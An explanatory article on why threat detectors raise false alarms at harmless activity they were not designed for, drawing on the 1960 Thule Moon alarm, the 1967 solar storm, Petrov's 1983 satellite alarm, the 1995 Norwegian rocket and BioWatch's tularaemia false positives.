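# How threat detectors handle harmless activity they have never seen

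## What a threat detector does when it meets something new

A threat detector is a system, automatic or human, that sorts observations into hostile and harmless and raises an alarm for the hostile ones. Examples include missile-warning radars, air-defence crews, intrusion detectors on computer networks and filters against misuse of AI models. The people who build or train them rely on what they know of attacks and ordinary activity, but ordinary activity keeps changing. Benign novelty is harmless activity of a kind missing from the data, rules or experience they relied on. In 1995, for example, Russian radars mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile. On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack because of echoes from the Moon.

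### The Thule alarm

Thule was the first station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the US Air Force began building in 1958 to give at least 15 minutes' notice of Soviet missiles coming over the North Pole. The station had four search radars, each with a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, each radar sent out two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees above it. A rising missile would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, which gave a computer the missile's position, course and speed. Because a ballistic missile coasts along a fixed arc once its engines stop, the computer could then estimate where the missile would land.

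In November 1957 the Air Force required a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The requirement did not cover the Moon, understandably, since the Moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away and the radar's estimated range was 2,500 nautical miles. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that no one had considered this problem during the design. Engineers at the prototype radar in Trinidad had tested lunar reflections earlier in 1960, but apparently nobody had worked out how the warning computer would handle them. An echo from the edge of the radar's range returns in about three hundredths of a second, while one from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. A radar that times every echo against its latest pulse will therefore place the Moon far too close.

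On 5 October, days after Thule began work, the rising Moon crossed the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper one. In Colorado, the operations centre of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, went to alarm level five, the highest level. Ray writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon, add that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, did the same. The Moon's speed was another clue, since planners expected a missile's whole flight to last between 33 and 46 minutes, and an object that takes 20 minutes to climb three and a half degrees is not moving like a missile.

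The staff had little else to go on. The second BMEWS station, in Alaska, gained its first detection capability only on 30 June 1961, according to NORAD's historical summary for the first half of that year. Thule also lacked the tracking radar that planners had intended for following single objects and reducing false alarms. The Air Force had postponed it for lack of money, and construction started that same October.

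Accounts differ on much of the rest. *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, a press report from a little over a year later, says the radar signalled a single missile. Time's *Television Actuals*, a review of a televised re-creation, describes more than a hundred objects on the screens and officers thinking of advising Washington to retaliate. *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a Thule technician, says thousands of warnings reached Cheyenne Mountain, where the doors stayed locked for hours. The detail about the doors cannot be right, because tunnelling at Cheyenne Mountain began only in June 1961. McManus probably heard the story from others, having worked on the tracking radar, which did not yet exist at Thule. Wright gives the reported certainty of the attack as 99.9 percent and notes that some versions describe a calm check and others a sense of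 panic.

Even the official histories disagree about whether the echoes appeared in one fan or both. Ray's version deserves the most weight because it draws on the contractor's final report and the command's half-yearly histories. The Pentagon study agrees with it on the main point, that there were no impact points and NORAD did not believe the alarm, but the two may share sources.

The Soviet premier Khrushchev's whereabouts were also evidence against an attack. Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), a Hungarian-American newspaper, reported that Slemon, the Canadian air marshal in charge that day, asked where Khrushchev was and was told New York City. An attack seemed inconceivable with him there, and the newspaper argued that it would have looked more credible if he had been working from a blast shelter. Ray's history does not mention the exchange. If it happened, it is uncomfortable as well as reassuring,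 because Slemon would have received a different answer if the same radar echoes had appeared on another day.

The fix relied on the long delay of the Moon's echo. McManus describes a "Moon Gater" that operators switched on when they expected moonrise in one of the radar's sectors. It shifted the receiver's frequency every second and a half. A missile's echo would nearly always return before the next shift, while the Moon's arrived after the frequency had changed. NORAD's commander approved a two-second interval in January 1961, which would work equally well. The shifting left the receivers slightly out of tune, and lights in the monitoring room routinely turned yellow.

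### Basic terms

A false alarm is an alarm set off by something other than an attack, and a miss is an attack that sets off no alarm. Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. *Early Advances in Radar Technology for Aircraft Detection* (Clark, 2000) describes a simple early version. The equipment compares the signal at each distance with a threshold and records a one if the signal exceeds it and a zero otherwise. It counts the ones as the beam sweeps past, and enough of them count as a target. Lowering the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms.

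No sensible threshold on signal strength would have removed the Moon's echo, because the echo was real and strong. Such a threshold separates signals from noise, but it can't be used to tell whether a signal comes from something hostile.

The base rate of an event, such as an attack, is how often it occurs among everything the detector observes. BMEWS has never had a real missile attack to detect, while the Moon rises over Greenland many times a year. When attacks are this rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

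The likelihood ratio tells how strongly an observation points one way or the other:

likelihood ratio = P(observation, if the cause is hostile) / P(observation, if the cause is harmless)

A ratio well above 1 favours an attack, and a ratio well below 1 favours a harmless cause. The missing impact points put the ratio well below 1, because a real salvo would almost certainly have produced some, while a harmless object on no ballistic path would often produce none. NORAD's staff did not need to write this down to reason that way.

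The likelihood ratio divides the probability of an observation under an attack by its probability under harmless causes. Estimating the second probability requires a list of harmless causes, and the estimate can be too low if the list leaves one out. If the list contains only meteors and atmospheric effects, a strong echo climbing through both radar fans looks nearly impossible without an attack, so the ratio is enormous. Adding the Moon to the list immediately lowers the ratio, although the radar data have not changed. A figure such as 99.9 percent can therefore be no more reliable than the list used to calculate it.

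A threat model is a set of stated assumptions about who might attack, how, and what signs the attack would give. The threat model for BMEWS was that the Soviet Union would launch intercontinental missiles by the shortest route, over the Pole, and that they would rise through the radar fans on arcs that a computer could extend to North America. This described the attacker but included almost nothing about the rest of the sky. A detector built on a threat model that is entirely correct about the enemy can still mistake the Moon for an attack.

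### Three designs

There are three main ways to build a threat detector, and each treats a new thing differently.

A signature detector holds rules that describe known attacks, such as a sequence of bytes from a known virus, and raises an alarm only when an observation matches a rule. Harmless new activity usually raises no alarm because it matches none of the rules, but it can set off a rule that describes an attack too loosely. For example, "a large object rising through both radar fans in the northern sector" describes the Moon as well as a Soviet missile. The detector also misses new kinds of attack, because they match none of its rules either.

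A classifier learns a boundary between examples that people have labelled hostile and examples they have labelled harmless. A basic classifier puts every input, however unfamiliar, on one side or the other. The side depends on which learned features the input shares, so errors on new activity are hard to predict. These errors can also come with high scores, because the score reflects where an input lies relative to the boundary, and an input can lie far on the hostile side without resembling any attack in the training data. Open-set methods are meant to address this by letting a classifier label an input "unknown".

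An anomaly detector learns only from normal activity and raises an alarm at whatever departs from it. It can therefore catch a kind of attack that nobody has seen before, but it also tends to raise an alarm at new harmless activity. It measures how unusual an activity is, and its users take unusualness as a sign of hostility. New harmless activity avoids an alarm only if it looks ordinary in the features the detector measures.

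Suppose a company installs a backup program that reads and encrypts every file on its computers at night. Ransomware, which locks up files so that criminals can demand payment, also encrypts files in bulk. A signature detector with rules for known ransomware programs raises no alarm, unless one of them flags any program that encrypts many files quickly. A classifier trained on ransomware and daytime office work will probably label the backup program as ransomware, because bulk encryption separated the two groups in its training data. An anomaly detector raises an alarm on the first night, and perhaps every night until somebody adds backups to its model of normal activity.

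Real systems often combine loose and strict rules. At Thule the alarm level seems to have followed a loose rule about objects in the radar fans, while the impact calculation applied a much stricter one. McManus recalls that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings (the frequency shifts that reveal motion) did not fit the model of a real threat, but the warnings still went out. The people receiving them noticed that the alarm level and the impact calculation disagreed.

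### Other causes of error

Many false alarms have nothing to do with benign novelty, and Thule soon had some of these too. Ray reports that after the Moon alarm, the radar registered spurious threats in a single fan. Investigators traced them to vehicles driving near the reflectors and to signal generators used for maintenance. These were sensor artefacts, which are signals that don't correspond to any object of the kind reported. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the generators to screened rooms.

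Then satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms in both fans, at Thule and in Alaska, until a modification in July 1961 stopped the alarms. This is a pure case of benign novelty, because the objects were real, moved fast through space, and came from an activity that had barely begun when the Air Force wrote its requirement in November 1957, a month after the first Sputnik. The Moon is a mixed case. Its echo was a sensor artefact, since there was no missile where the radar placed one, and the Moon was new only to the detector. It still counts as novelty here, because the term covers anything the detector's makers had not provided for, however old it is.

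Two later false alarms at NORAD began inside its own computers. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning display. Press reports said a staff member had loaded a training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the alarm to test software that got into the live system in a way NORAD could not reproduce. In June 1980 a computer put twos in place of zeros in routine messages, which then showed 2 and later 200 submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip.

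In both cases the missile-warning sensors showed no attack, and commanders could call off the response. Checking other sensors can catch a fault in one computer or an operator's mistake, but it works much less well when the cause is a harmless, unfamiliar object, because other sensors can detect the object too. On 3 October 1979 a warning radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. A second radar might well have confirmed that something was coming down.

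New kinds of attack are harder to distinguish from harmless new activity, because the detector has seen neither before. Wainstein and colleagues list several that BMEWS could not cover properly, including missiles launched from submarines off the US coasts and intercontinental missiles on unusually low paths. An adversary can also deceive a detector by making an attack look harmless or by feeding it false signs of an attack. Unfamiliarity alone is therefore weak evidence of what is happening, since a research rocket, a new weapon and a trick can all be unfamiliar.

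### Designing around an adversary

Flood gauges and threat detectors both meet conditions their makers did not foresee, but a threat detector also has an opponent trying to fool it, and its designers concentrate on that opponent. Spending on BMEWS followed this pattern. When funds ran short, Thule got its search radars first and had to wait for the tracking radar. Tracking helped to predict impacts as well as to weed out false alarms, so the delay was not simply indifference to false alarms. In 1961 the Air Defense Command asked for ten anti-jamming "fixes" at an estimated cost of more than $40 million. Meanwhile, repairs to deal with the Moon, the vehicles and the satellites came only after each had set off alarms, and it seems that nobody had the job of asking what else might cross the radar beams.

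Fear of missing a real attack also favors a low alarm threshold. Bombers had to take off before the missiles landed, and the 15 minutes of warning from BMEWS became the standard for crews on alert. If the system missed an attack, the United States could lose much of its bomber force. A false alarm did less harm because, as Wainstein and colleagues point out, commanders could launch bombers on doubtful warning and call them back. They could not call back missiles. A threshold low enough to make sense for scrambling bombers would be reckless for launching missiles, because the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on the response that follows it.

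When new activity looks harmless, that is normally evidence that it is harmless. But if analysts assume that a clever attacker would imitate harmless activity, they will consider a harmless appearance about as probable under attack as without one. The likelihood ratio then moves toward 1, and the appearance no longer clears the activity. If analysts go further and treat a harmless appearance as proof of cunning, no observation could change their minds.

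Interference raises a similar difficulty. An enemy could jam, deceive or black out BMEWS, and Wainstein and colleagues write that such interference could itself be a potential indicator of attack. Treating it as one is reasonable, because that removes much of the benefit of blinding the radar. But accidents also interrupted the system. Fishing trawlers cut the submarine cables that carried Thule's data, and on 24 November 1961 a failure at a telephone relay station in Colorado cut off the system's warnings to both NORAD and Strategic Air Command. The crew of a B-52 near Thule had to confirm that the station was still there.

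A sign that something is harmless stays useful if an attacker cannot copy it and still carry out the attack. In 1960 the missing impact points were such a sign, because a ballistic warhead must follow a path to its target. Later in the decade the Soviet Union began testing weapons that travelled part of the way in orbit, which Wainstein and colleagues count among the ways to evade BMEWS. With such weapons, an orbital path is no longer good evidence that an object is a satellite, and a filter that stops satellites from raising false alarms could also let a weapon through.

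## Missile-warning false alarms caused by harmless events

Nobody had planned for the Moon's echoes at Thule, but somebody already understood the causes of three later alarms. By the time of the 1967 alarm, radar specialists knew that the Sun gives off radio noise. The designers of the Soviet warning satellites had chosen an orbit that kept out most reflected sunlight, but sunlight still set off an alarm in 1983. Norway had told Russia in writing about the research rocket that caused the 1995 alarm. For each alarm, an investigator needs to establish what was new, what the warning system or its staff compared it with, what exposed the error and what people changed afterwards.

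### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967 a group of sunspots produced three flares in under two hours, along with a burst of radio noise that was, at some frequencies, the strongest astronomers had yet measured. Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues reconstruct the day in *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event*, using observatory records and the memories of Air Force officers, several of them co-authors. By then BMEWS had stations in Greenland, Alaska and Yorkshire, all operating at 440 megahertz. Nobody was measuring the Sun at that frequency, but an observatory in Massachusetts recorded 373,000 solar flux units at 606 megahertz. About 1,000 units can be enough to interfere with a mobile-phone base station whose antenna faces the rising or setting Sun.

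A radar receiver has to pick out faint echoes of its own pulses, and strong noise at the same frequency drowns them out. In late May the Sun hardly sets in the far north. It was low in the sky, where the BMEWS radars were pointed, and their fixed reflectors could not turn away from it. Thule was particularly well aligned with the Sun, and even radars that faced elsewhere probably picked up some of the Sun's noise from the side or from behind.

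The burst looked like jamming, and commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning radars as a potential act of war. The burst came as fighting was intensifying in Vietnam and war in the Middle East was days away. NORAD had accepted a major upgrade to BMEWS only on 15 May, so its staff had had eight days to learn how the upgraded system behaved. Solar noise was an old problem, and some apparent enemy jamming of radar in the Second World War had turned out to come from the Sun, but a burst this strong was new.

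A small solar forecasting office inside NORAD's headquarters at Cheyenne Mountain corrected the mistake. The Air Force had opened the office in 1965 with one forecaster and one observer, and by 1967 it operated around the clock. Observers in New Mexico and Massachusetts were watching the flares as they happened, and the forecasters used their reports to persuade NORAD that the Sun was probably the cause. According to National Geographic, this took about ten minutes. A jammer could have produced the noise at 440 megahertz, but not a simultaneous visible flare on the Sun or noise across most of the radio spectrum.

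National Geographic also says that charged particles from the flare caused the interference, but this does not fit the timing. Radio noise from the flare reaches the Earth in about eight minutes, whereas the particles began to disrupt radio over the Arctic at about 23:30 universal time, nearly five hours after the main flare.

How close the bombers came to taking off is less certain. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, at least a few crews ran to their aircraft and some may have gone as far as the runway, but no detailed accounts from each base exist. The aircraft stayed on the ground. The American Geophysical Union's press release *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* credits the forecasters with averting a potential nuclear exchange. That is a strong claim given the evidence for the military side, which is far weaker than the evidence for the radio burst. It consists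 mainly of recollections, tributes to the forecasters' late commander and a 1995 presentation that calls the episode a "near incident" without describing it.

However, the storm that set off the alarm also weakened one safeguard. Commanders could recall bombers only by radio, and the flares were disrupting long-distance radio on the sunlit side of the Earth. Crews had orders to complete their mission unless they received a clear recall.

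Afterwards the Air Force expanded the forecasting service. Within months it added a section for the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper air that bends and absorbs radio signals, and in late 1968 it announced a wider Space Environment Support System. The lasting change was that duty staff now had forecasters who could warn them about the Sun, though solar activity could still cause false radar detections. After a strong flare on 15 July 2002, a NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning its screens showed several incoming objects that did not exist.

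### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet Union's first warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), detected the infrared light of missile exhaust. From directly above, that light appears against the Earth, where sunlit clouds can also be bright. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how the Soviet designers tried to avoid this problem. They put the satellites into long oval orbits that lasted 12 hours and ranged from about 1,200 km to about 32,000 km above the Earth. Once a day, each satellite reached its high point over northern Europe. From there, the American missile fields were at the edge of the Earth's disc, so a rising missile soon appeared against black space.

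The shallow view also reduced false alarms from reflected sunlight. The satellites probably used infrared wavelengths of 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, at which hot exhaust glows brightly and the water vapour and carbon dioxide in cold air absorb light. Sunlight reflected from the ground or from low clouds crossed a long slanting path through the air, which absorbed most of it. The air also hid a missile until it had climbed to 10 to 15 km at the shorter wavelength or 30 to 40 km at the longer one. The designers gave up detecting missiles in roughly the first minute of flight in return for fewer false alarms.

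Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, a satellite called Cosmos 1382 was near the highest point of its orbit, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay directly between it and the Sun. Forden and colleagues think that there were scattered high clouds above Malmstrom, higher than most of the air that absorbs light. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but in this alignment, which occurs near the autumn equinox, they could reflect it towards the satellite like mirrors. As one cloud after another caught the light, the computer reported one launch and then four more.

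This reconstruction is presented as a guess, but it agrees with what is known of the official inquiry. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that a high-level commission reportedly blamed software that mishandled the signal in difficult lighting. The designers had therefore considered reflected sunlight but missed one arrangement of Sun, cloud and satellite. The military had formally accepted the system in December 1982, so this was its first September equinox in regular service.

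Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south of Moscow. His crew found no fault in the equipment or software. The computer gave its warning the highest reliability rating. According to a case study by Chatham House, a London research institute, the rating made Petrov more suspicious, because the system was technically incapable of that much certainty. He also knew the system was new and had given false alarms before.

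Accounts differ about the satellite's pictures, which operators watched on separate screens. Podvig writes that the pictures showed no launch, while according to the Chatham House study, bad weather prevented a visual check. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian article, points out that Petrov said in some interviews that the lack of visual confirmation helped him decide, and in others that he was not allowed to use the operators' information.

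Petrov's best-known reason was the number of missiles. He told the reporter David Hoffman that nobody opens a war "with only five missiles", in an interview quoted in Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022). His reasoning was good, because a surprise attack meant to disarm the Soviet Union would have needed far more than five missiles, while a few bright clouds could easily produce five false launches. The computer, however, issued a launch alarm for a single launch, and several launches were enough to raise it to a "missile attack" warning.

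Petrov also mentioned that the radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence of a false alarm. Ground radars could give about 15 minutes' warning, and the Soviet Union had built the satellites to extend this to perhaps 30. In one interview Petrov said he telephoned his superiors two minutes after the alarm. If so, missiles from Montana would still have been well below the radars' horizon, and the radars would have detected nothing whether the attack was real or not, so the likelihood ratio for that observation was close to 1.

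Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50 and reported it as false. Whether he prevented a war depends on what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. The computer had apparently already passed the alarm up the chain of command. At least three more command centres would have assessed it there, according to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which Podvig directs. Soviet plans called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. On a satellite warning alone, the leadership could have been expected to issue at most a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order but does not order a launch.

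The Chatham House study says the warning could very easily have led to nuclear war. But it also says Soviet forces were probably meant to launch under attack and not on warning, which makes "very easily" hard to defend. The PIR Center article understates Petrov's influence when it argues that he could not have affected a launch because the decision was not his. His assessment went up the same chain as the alarm, and a mistaken confirmation would have made the error harder for the next officer to recognise. Podvig thinks others would probably have recognised it anyway, which seems right, though he admits nobody knows what would have followed if Petrov had confirmed the attack.

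Part of the protection against false alarms came from officers' distrust of Soviet equipment. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. But the same distrust might have made officers just as slow to believe a genuine warning.

In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the American missile fields from a different angle, so the Sun could not dazzle both views at once. Engineers also changed the Oko satellites' hardware and software to filter out reflected sunlight. Because Oko sent nearly all its raw data to the ground, they could build up a record of natural backgrounds over the years. The American satellites could not provide such a record because they discarded most of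 their data in orbit.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, at about 06:24 universal time, a team of American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway. The launch was meant to study a fountain of charged particles that rises from the upper atmosphere, according to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*. The rocket flew north over Svalbard, reached nearly 1,500 km and came down on the polar ice. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported the next day that it was the largest research rocket launched from Andøya, after 607 earlier ones.

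Norway had announced the launch. Its foreign ministry sent embassies in Oslo a notice dated 21 December 1994, which the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005) has published. The notice gave a launch period of 15 January to 10 February, daily hours of 5 a.m. to noon local time, and the areas where each stage would fall, the last centred about 1,800 km north of the launch site. The launch took place within the announced hours. But the notice was mainly a warning to ships. It called the Black Brant "a four stage configuration" but did not mention how high it would fly or that it was larger than earlier rockets. It also told the embassies that they need not reply, so Norway had no way of knowing whether the message had reached a radar station.

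Podvig thinks the launch notice most likely never reached the radar operators, and perhaps not the warning command centre either. In 2005 he also suggested that somebody may have registered the notice and expected another small rocket. If so, delivery was not the problem. After some 600 harmless launches, the staff had good reason to think they knew what an Andøya rocket looked like.

The warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, could measure where the rocket's parts were and how fast they moved, but not how large they were. Forden and colleagues compared the flight with that of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile, and found an unlucky series of matches:

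- The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to see.
- The third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, but its momentum carried it up into view. It then trailed behind the fourth stage much as a Trident's discarded first stage trails behind the missile.
- The fourth stage, still firing, had about the speed and height of a Trident during its second stage.
- The rocket threw off its nosecone at a height and speed similar to a Trident's.

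According to one analysis, the radar's computer almost certainly had instructions to raise an alarm when it found this pattern. Russia has never published the details. *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes a simpler explanation from Anatoly Sokolov, a general in the warning forces. He said that civilian and military rockets look practically the same early in flight, and that this rocket could have travelled 3,500 km on a different path.

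Two of the most reassuring facts about the rocket, that it was alone and flying away from Russia, did not rule out an attack. Russian planners worried that the United States might open a war by exploding a warhead high above the Arctic to blind their radars. The first missile in such an attack might well be alone, and it need not head for Russia. The rocket crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, and a Trident missile on the same path could have blinded the radars.

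Two other facts counted against an attack. First, Forden and colleagues argue that Russia's satellites, which had full coverage of the American missile fields at the time, must have shown that no land-based missiles were coming, and there is little point in blinding a radar unless other missiles follow. The satellites could not watch the oceans for more Tridents, which may explain why Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert. Second, the rocket's path was clear by then. An officer at a warning station later told the newspaper *Izvestia* that it was heading for Spitsbergen and required no extraordinary action.

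The public received less accurate information than the military. The news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot the missile down, although Russia had no missile defences in the area. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. The Oslo Nuclear Project, a University of Oslo group working from newly available archives, describes the Norwegian authorities as shocked. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

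### Did the 1995 alarm nearly cause a launch?

The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had for the first time used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal that links the president to the military command. Much of the incident's reputation comes from this statement. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects later accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control expert, wrote that Yeltsin had only minutes to decide, and that "we believe" his senior officers told him he had to launch. In *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, Wright (2015) also writes that the experiment led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack on the United States.

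Podvig disagrees. He has found no disinterested source with knowledge of the system who confirms that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated Yeltsin's briefcase to him a day later. Yeltsin and the military both had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look weak, and the forces that ran the warning system were trying to avoid a takeover by the missile forces. Podvig also argues that Russia's system was not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and that its commanders would have waited for explosions on Russian soil. In 2020 he rated the incident's danger at 3 out of 10.

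His view of how far the alarm went up the chain of command has changed. The article he wrote with Forden and Postol in 2000 counts the 1995 alarm among the false alarms that nearly triggered nuclear war, and describes Yeltsin as taking part in the assessment. In 2005, in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, it still seemed to him that the alarm had reached the top. By 2020 he considered it highly unlikely that it had reached Yeltsin. These changes show how little firm evidence there is about what happened at levels of command above the radar station.

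The warning system certainly made a serious error, but the evidence that Russia came close to launching is poor, whether or not the alert reached Yeltsin's briefcase. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believed that the alert did reach Yeltsin, but he also reported that it ended within minutes and apparently never reached the missile crews. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress in 1996 of "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". No account in Podvig's review describes Yeltsin issuing even the preliminary command. The main support for the claim that Yeltsin's officers urged him to launch is a statement by Cirincione that is worded as "we believe" and names no witness.

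*How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (Common Dreams, 2015) makes a more careful case for alarm, arguing that the 1995 alert might have ended in a launch had it come during a political crisis. Podvig's reassurance depends on procedures, which can change. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch against it as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks this may be meant mainly to keep opponents guessing, but he also writes that a real move to launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

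### The announced launch of January 1999

The scientists wanted to send a second rocket into the same region, which made people nervous. Sokov's 1997 memo for PONARS Eurasia, *Could Norway Trigger a Nuclear War?*, addressed fears that Russia had a "dead hand" system that could fire missiles automatically on warning. Sokov took the 1995 alarm as evidence that no such system existed and concluded that Norway could launch the second rocket safely.

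The new rocket, CAPER, was another Black Brant XII from Andøya. NASA's *Arctic CAPER still standing by for launch* (1999) gives a planned height of about 1,400 km and a flight time of 25 minutes. The team was ready on 11 January 1999 but waited for better weather and a suitable aurora, with a new launch window every night. Such delays are normal for this kind of research, so an advance notice can rarely give the exact minute of a launch.

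Norway again notified Russia of a rocket launch, and this time nothing went wrong. The Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* reports that on 21 January Russian media carried a statement from the country's missile forces that their sensors had detected the rocket and confirmed that its path posed no threat. The foundation took this as a sign that Russia's foreign and defence ministries were communicating better, and that the warning computers could now better distinguish friendly rockets from hostile ones.

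The first conclusion is plausible, but the second does not follow. A rocket of the same type on a similar flight would have looked about as much like a Trident as the 1995 rocket did, and the computer may well have matched it to a Trident again. The staff certainly knew more by then, because the 1995 launch had made this type of rocket famous and given them good reason to expect another. One launch without a false alarm is not enough to show how much of the improvement came from the notice, from experience or from changes to the software.

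### The three alarms compared

| | Solar storm, 1967 | Satellite alarm, 1983 | Research rocket, 1995 | What they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was new | A record burst of solar radio noise | Mirror-like reflections from high clouds | The largest research rocket yet from Andøya | A familiar kind of harmless cause, in an unfamiliar strength, arrangement or size |
| What it resembled | Soviet jamming | Missiles leaving Montana | A Trident on a path suited to blinding radars | A form of attack that planners already feared |
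| What exposed the error | Solar observers' reports of a flare | Too few missiles, on a new and unreliable system | A path away from Russia and, probably, no launches on satellite | People weighing evidence beyond the match that raised the alarm |
| What changed | A larger solar forecasting service | A second viewing angle and better filtering | Norway's notification procedures | Better information about harmless causes |

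## Choosing signs that separate hostile activity from harmless activity

The large research rocket that Norway launched in 1995 looked like a Trident missile, so the features they shared were weak evidence of a Trident. A sign is evidence of an attack only to the extent that it is more common in attacks than in harmless activity, including kinds of harmless activity that nobody has listed. Designers study attacks, so they usually know much more about how often an attack would produce a sign than about how often harmless activity would.

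### How a sign loses its value

Suppose a city tests a million air samples for a dangerous bacterium, and ten of them come from attacks. The test detects nine of those ten. It also gives a positive result for one in every 100,000 harmless samples, or about ten in all. The same arithmetic applies to any detector.

Now a harmless relative of the bacterium starts turning up in one sample in 1,000, and the test reacts to it half the time. The chance of a positive result from a harmless sample is the sum over all harmless causes:

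P(sign, if harmless) = sum of P(cause) × P(sign, if that cause)

It used to be 0.00001. The relative adds 0.001 × 0.5, which brings it to 0.00051.

| | Before the relative appears | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack samples that test positive | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless samples that test positive | about 10 | about 510 |
| Likelihood ratio | 90,000 | about 1,800 |
| Share of positives that are attacks | 47% | 1.7% |

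The test detects attacks as well as before, but its likelihood ratio has fallen about fiftyfold. A designer who doesn't know about the relative will leave its term out of the sum and still believe that nearly half of all positives are attacks.

Adding a second test may not help if the relative carries the DNA that both tests look for, because it will set off both and the 500 extra false alarms will remain. Two tests that each erred on one harmless sample in 100,000 would both be wrong on only one in ten billion, but only if their errors were independent. A much cruder second test that reacts to only one relative in 50 would cut the 500 false alarms to about ten. The best second sign is therefore one that the most likely harmless cause does not produce.

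### BioWatch and the relatives of tularaemia

BioWatch is a network of air samplers in more than 30 American metropolitan areas, meant to detect a biological attack before people fall ill. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) installed the first samplers in 2003, within 80 days of the president announcing the programme. It still operates and costs about $89 million a year, according to DHS's *BioWatch* (2026).

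Each sampler draws air through a filter, which staff take to a public health laboratory, usually once a day. Technicians extract the DNA and run a polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of it repeatedly until even a trace is measurable. The laboratory first runs one test for each threat agent. If one is positive, it runs several more that target other stretches of the same agent's DNA. If those are positive too, it declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result".

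Laboratories declared 149 such results from 2003 through 2014, and none came from an attack or a threat to public health, according to *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. All involved tests for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia. Most were for *Francisella*, and investigators attributed these to a harmless relative that lives in the environment.

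The second round of tests failed to exclude the pathogen's relatives, probably because they share so much of its DNA. Öhrman, Sahl and colleagues compared 327 genomes of *F. tularensis* with 172 from its relatives and found very few regions unique to the pathogen (*Reorganized Genomic Taxonomy of Francisellaceae Enables Design of Robust Environmental PCR Assays*, 2021). Several tests aimed at different stretches of DNA could therefore all react to the same harmless bacterium.

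Experts told GAO that before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to measure how common these relatives were. But a 2012 Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in CIDRAP News' *Public health officials respond to critique of BioWatch* (2012), found that the Pentagon had already assembled scientists to survey natural pathogens and so prevent false alarms. The group disbanded in the rush to launch BioWatch. Both accounts may be true, since a survey of known pathogens could easily have missed relatives that nobody had named.

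Published counts of the false alarms differ. The newspaper counted 56 through 2008, while GAO's yearly figures add up to 87 for the same period. In 2012 Alexander Garza, DHS's chief medical officer, put the total at 37 in 7 million tests. GAO counted each sampler separately, so one patch of bacteria drifting across a city could be counted several times, which may explain part of the gap. Even by GAO's count, the error rate was impressively low, at fewer than one false alarm per 40,000 tests, but every alarm was false.

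DHS changed the tests in three steps. In August 2011 it set a stricter limit on how many rounds of copying a test may take to give a positive result, which excludes more accidental matches but can also exclude a real trace. From November 2011 it replaced the screening tests with Defense Department tests that look for different stretches of DNA. In December 2012 it added tests designed to distinguish disease-causing *Francisella* from its harmless relatives. Positive results fell from 23 in 2010 to 14 in 2011, 5 in 2012, and none in 2013 or 2014.

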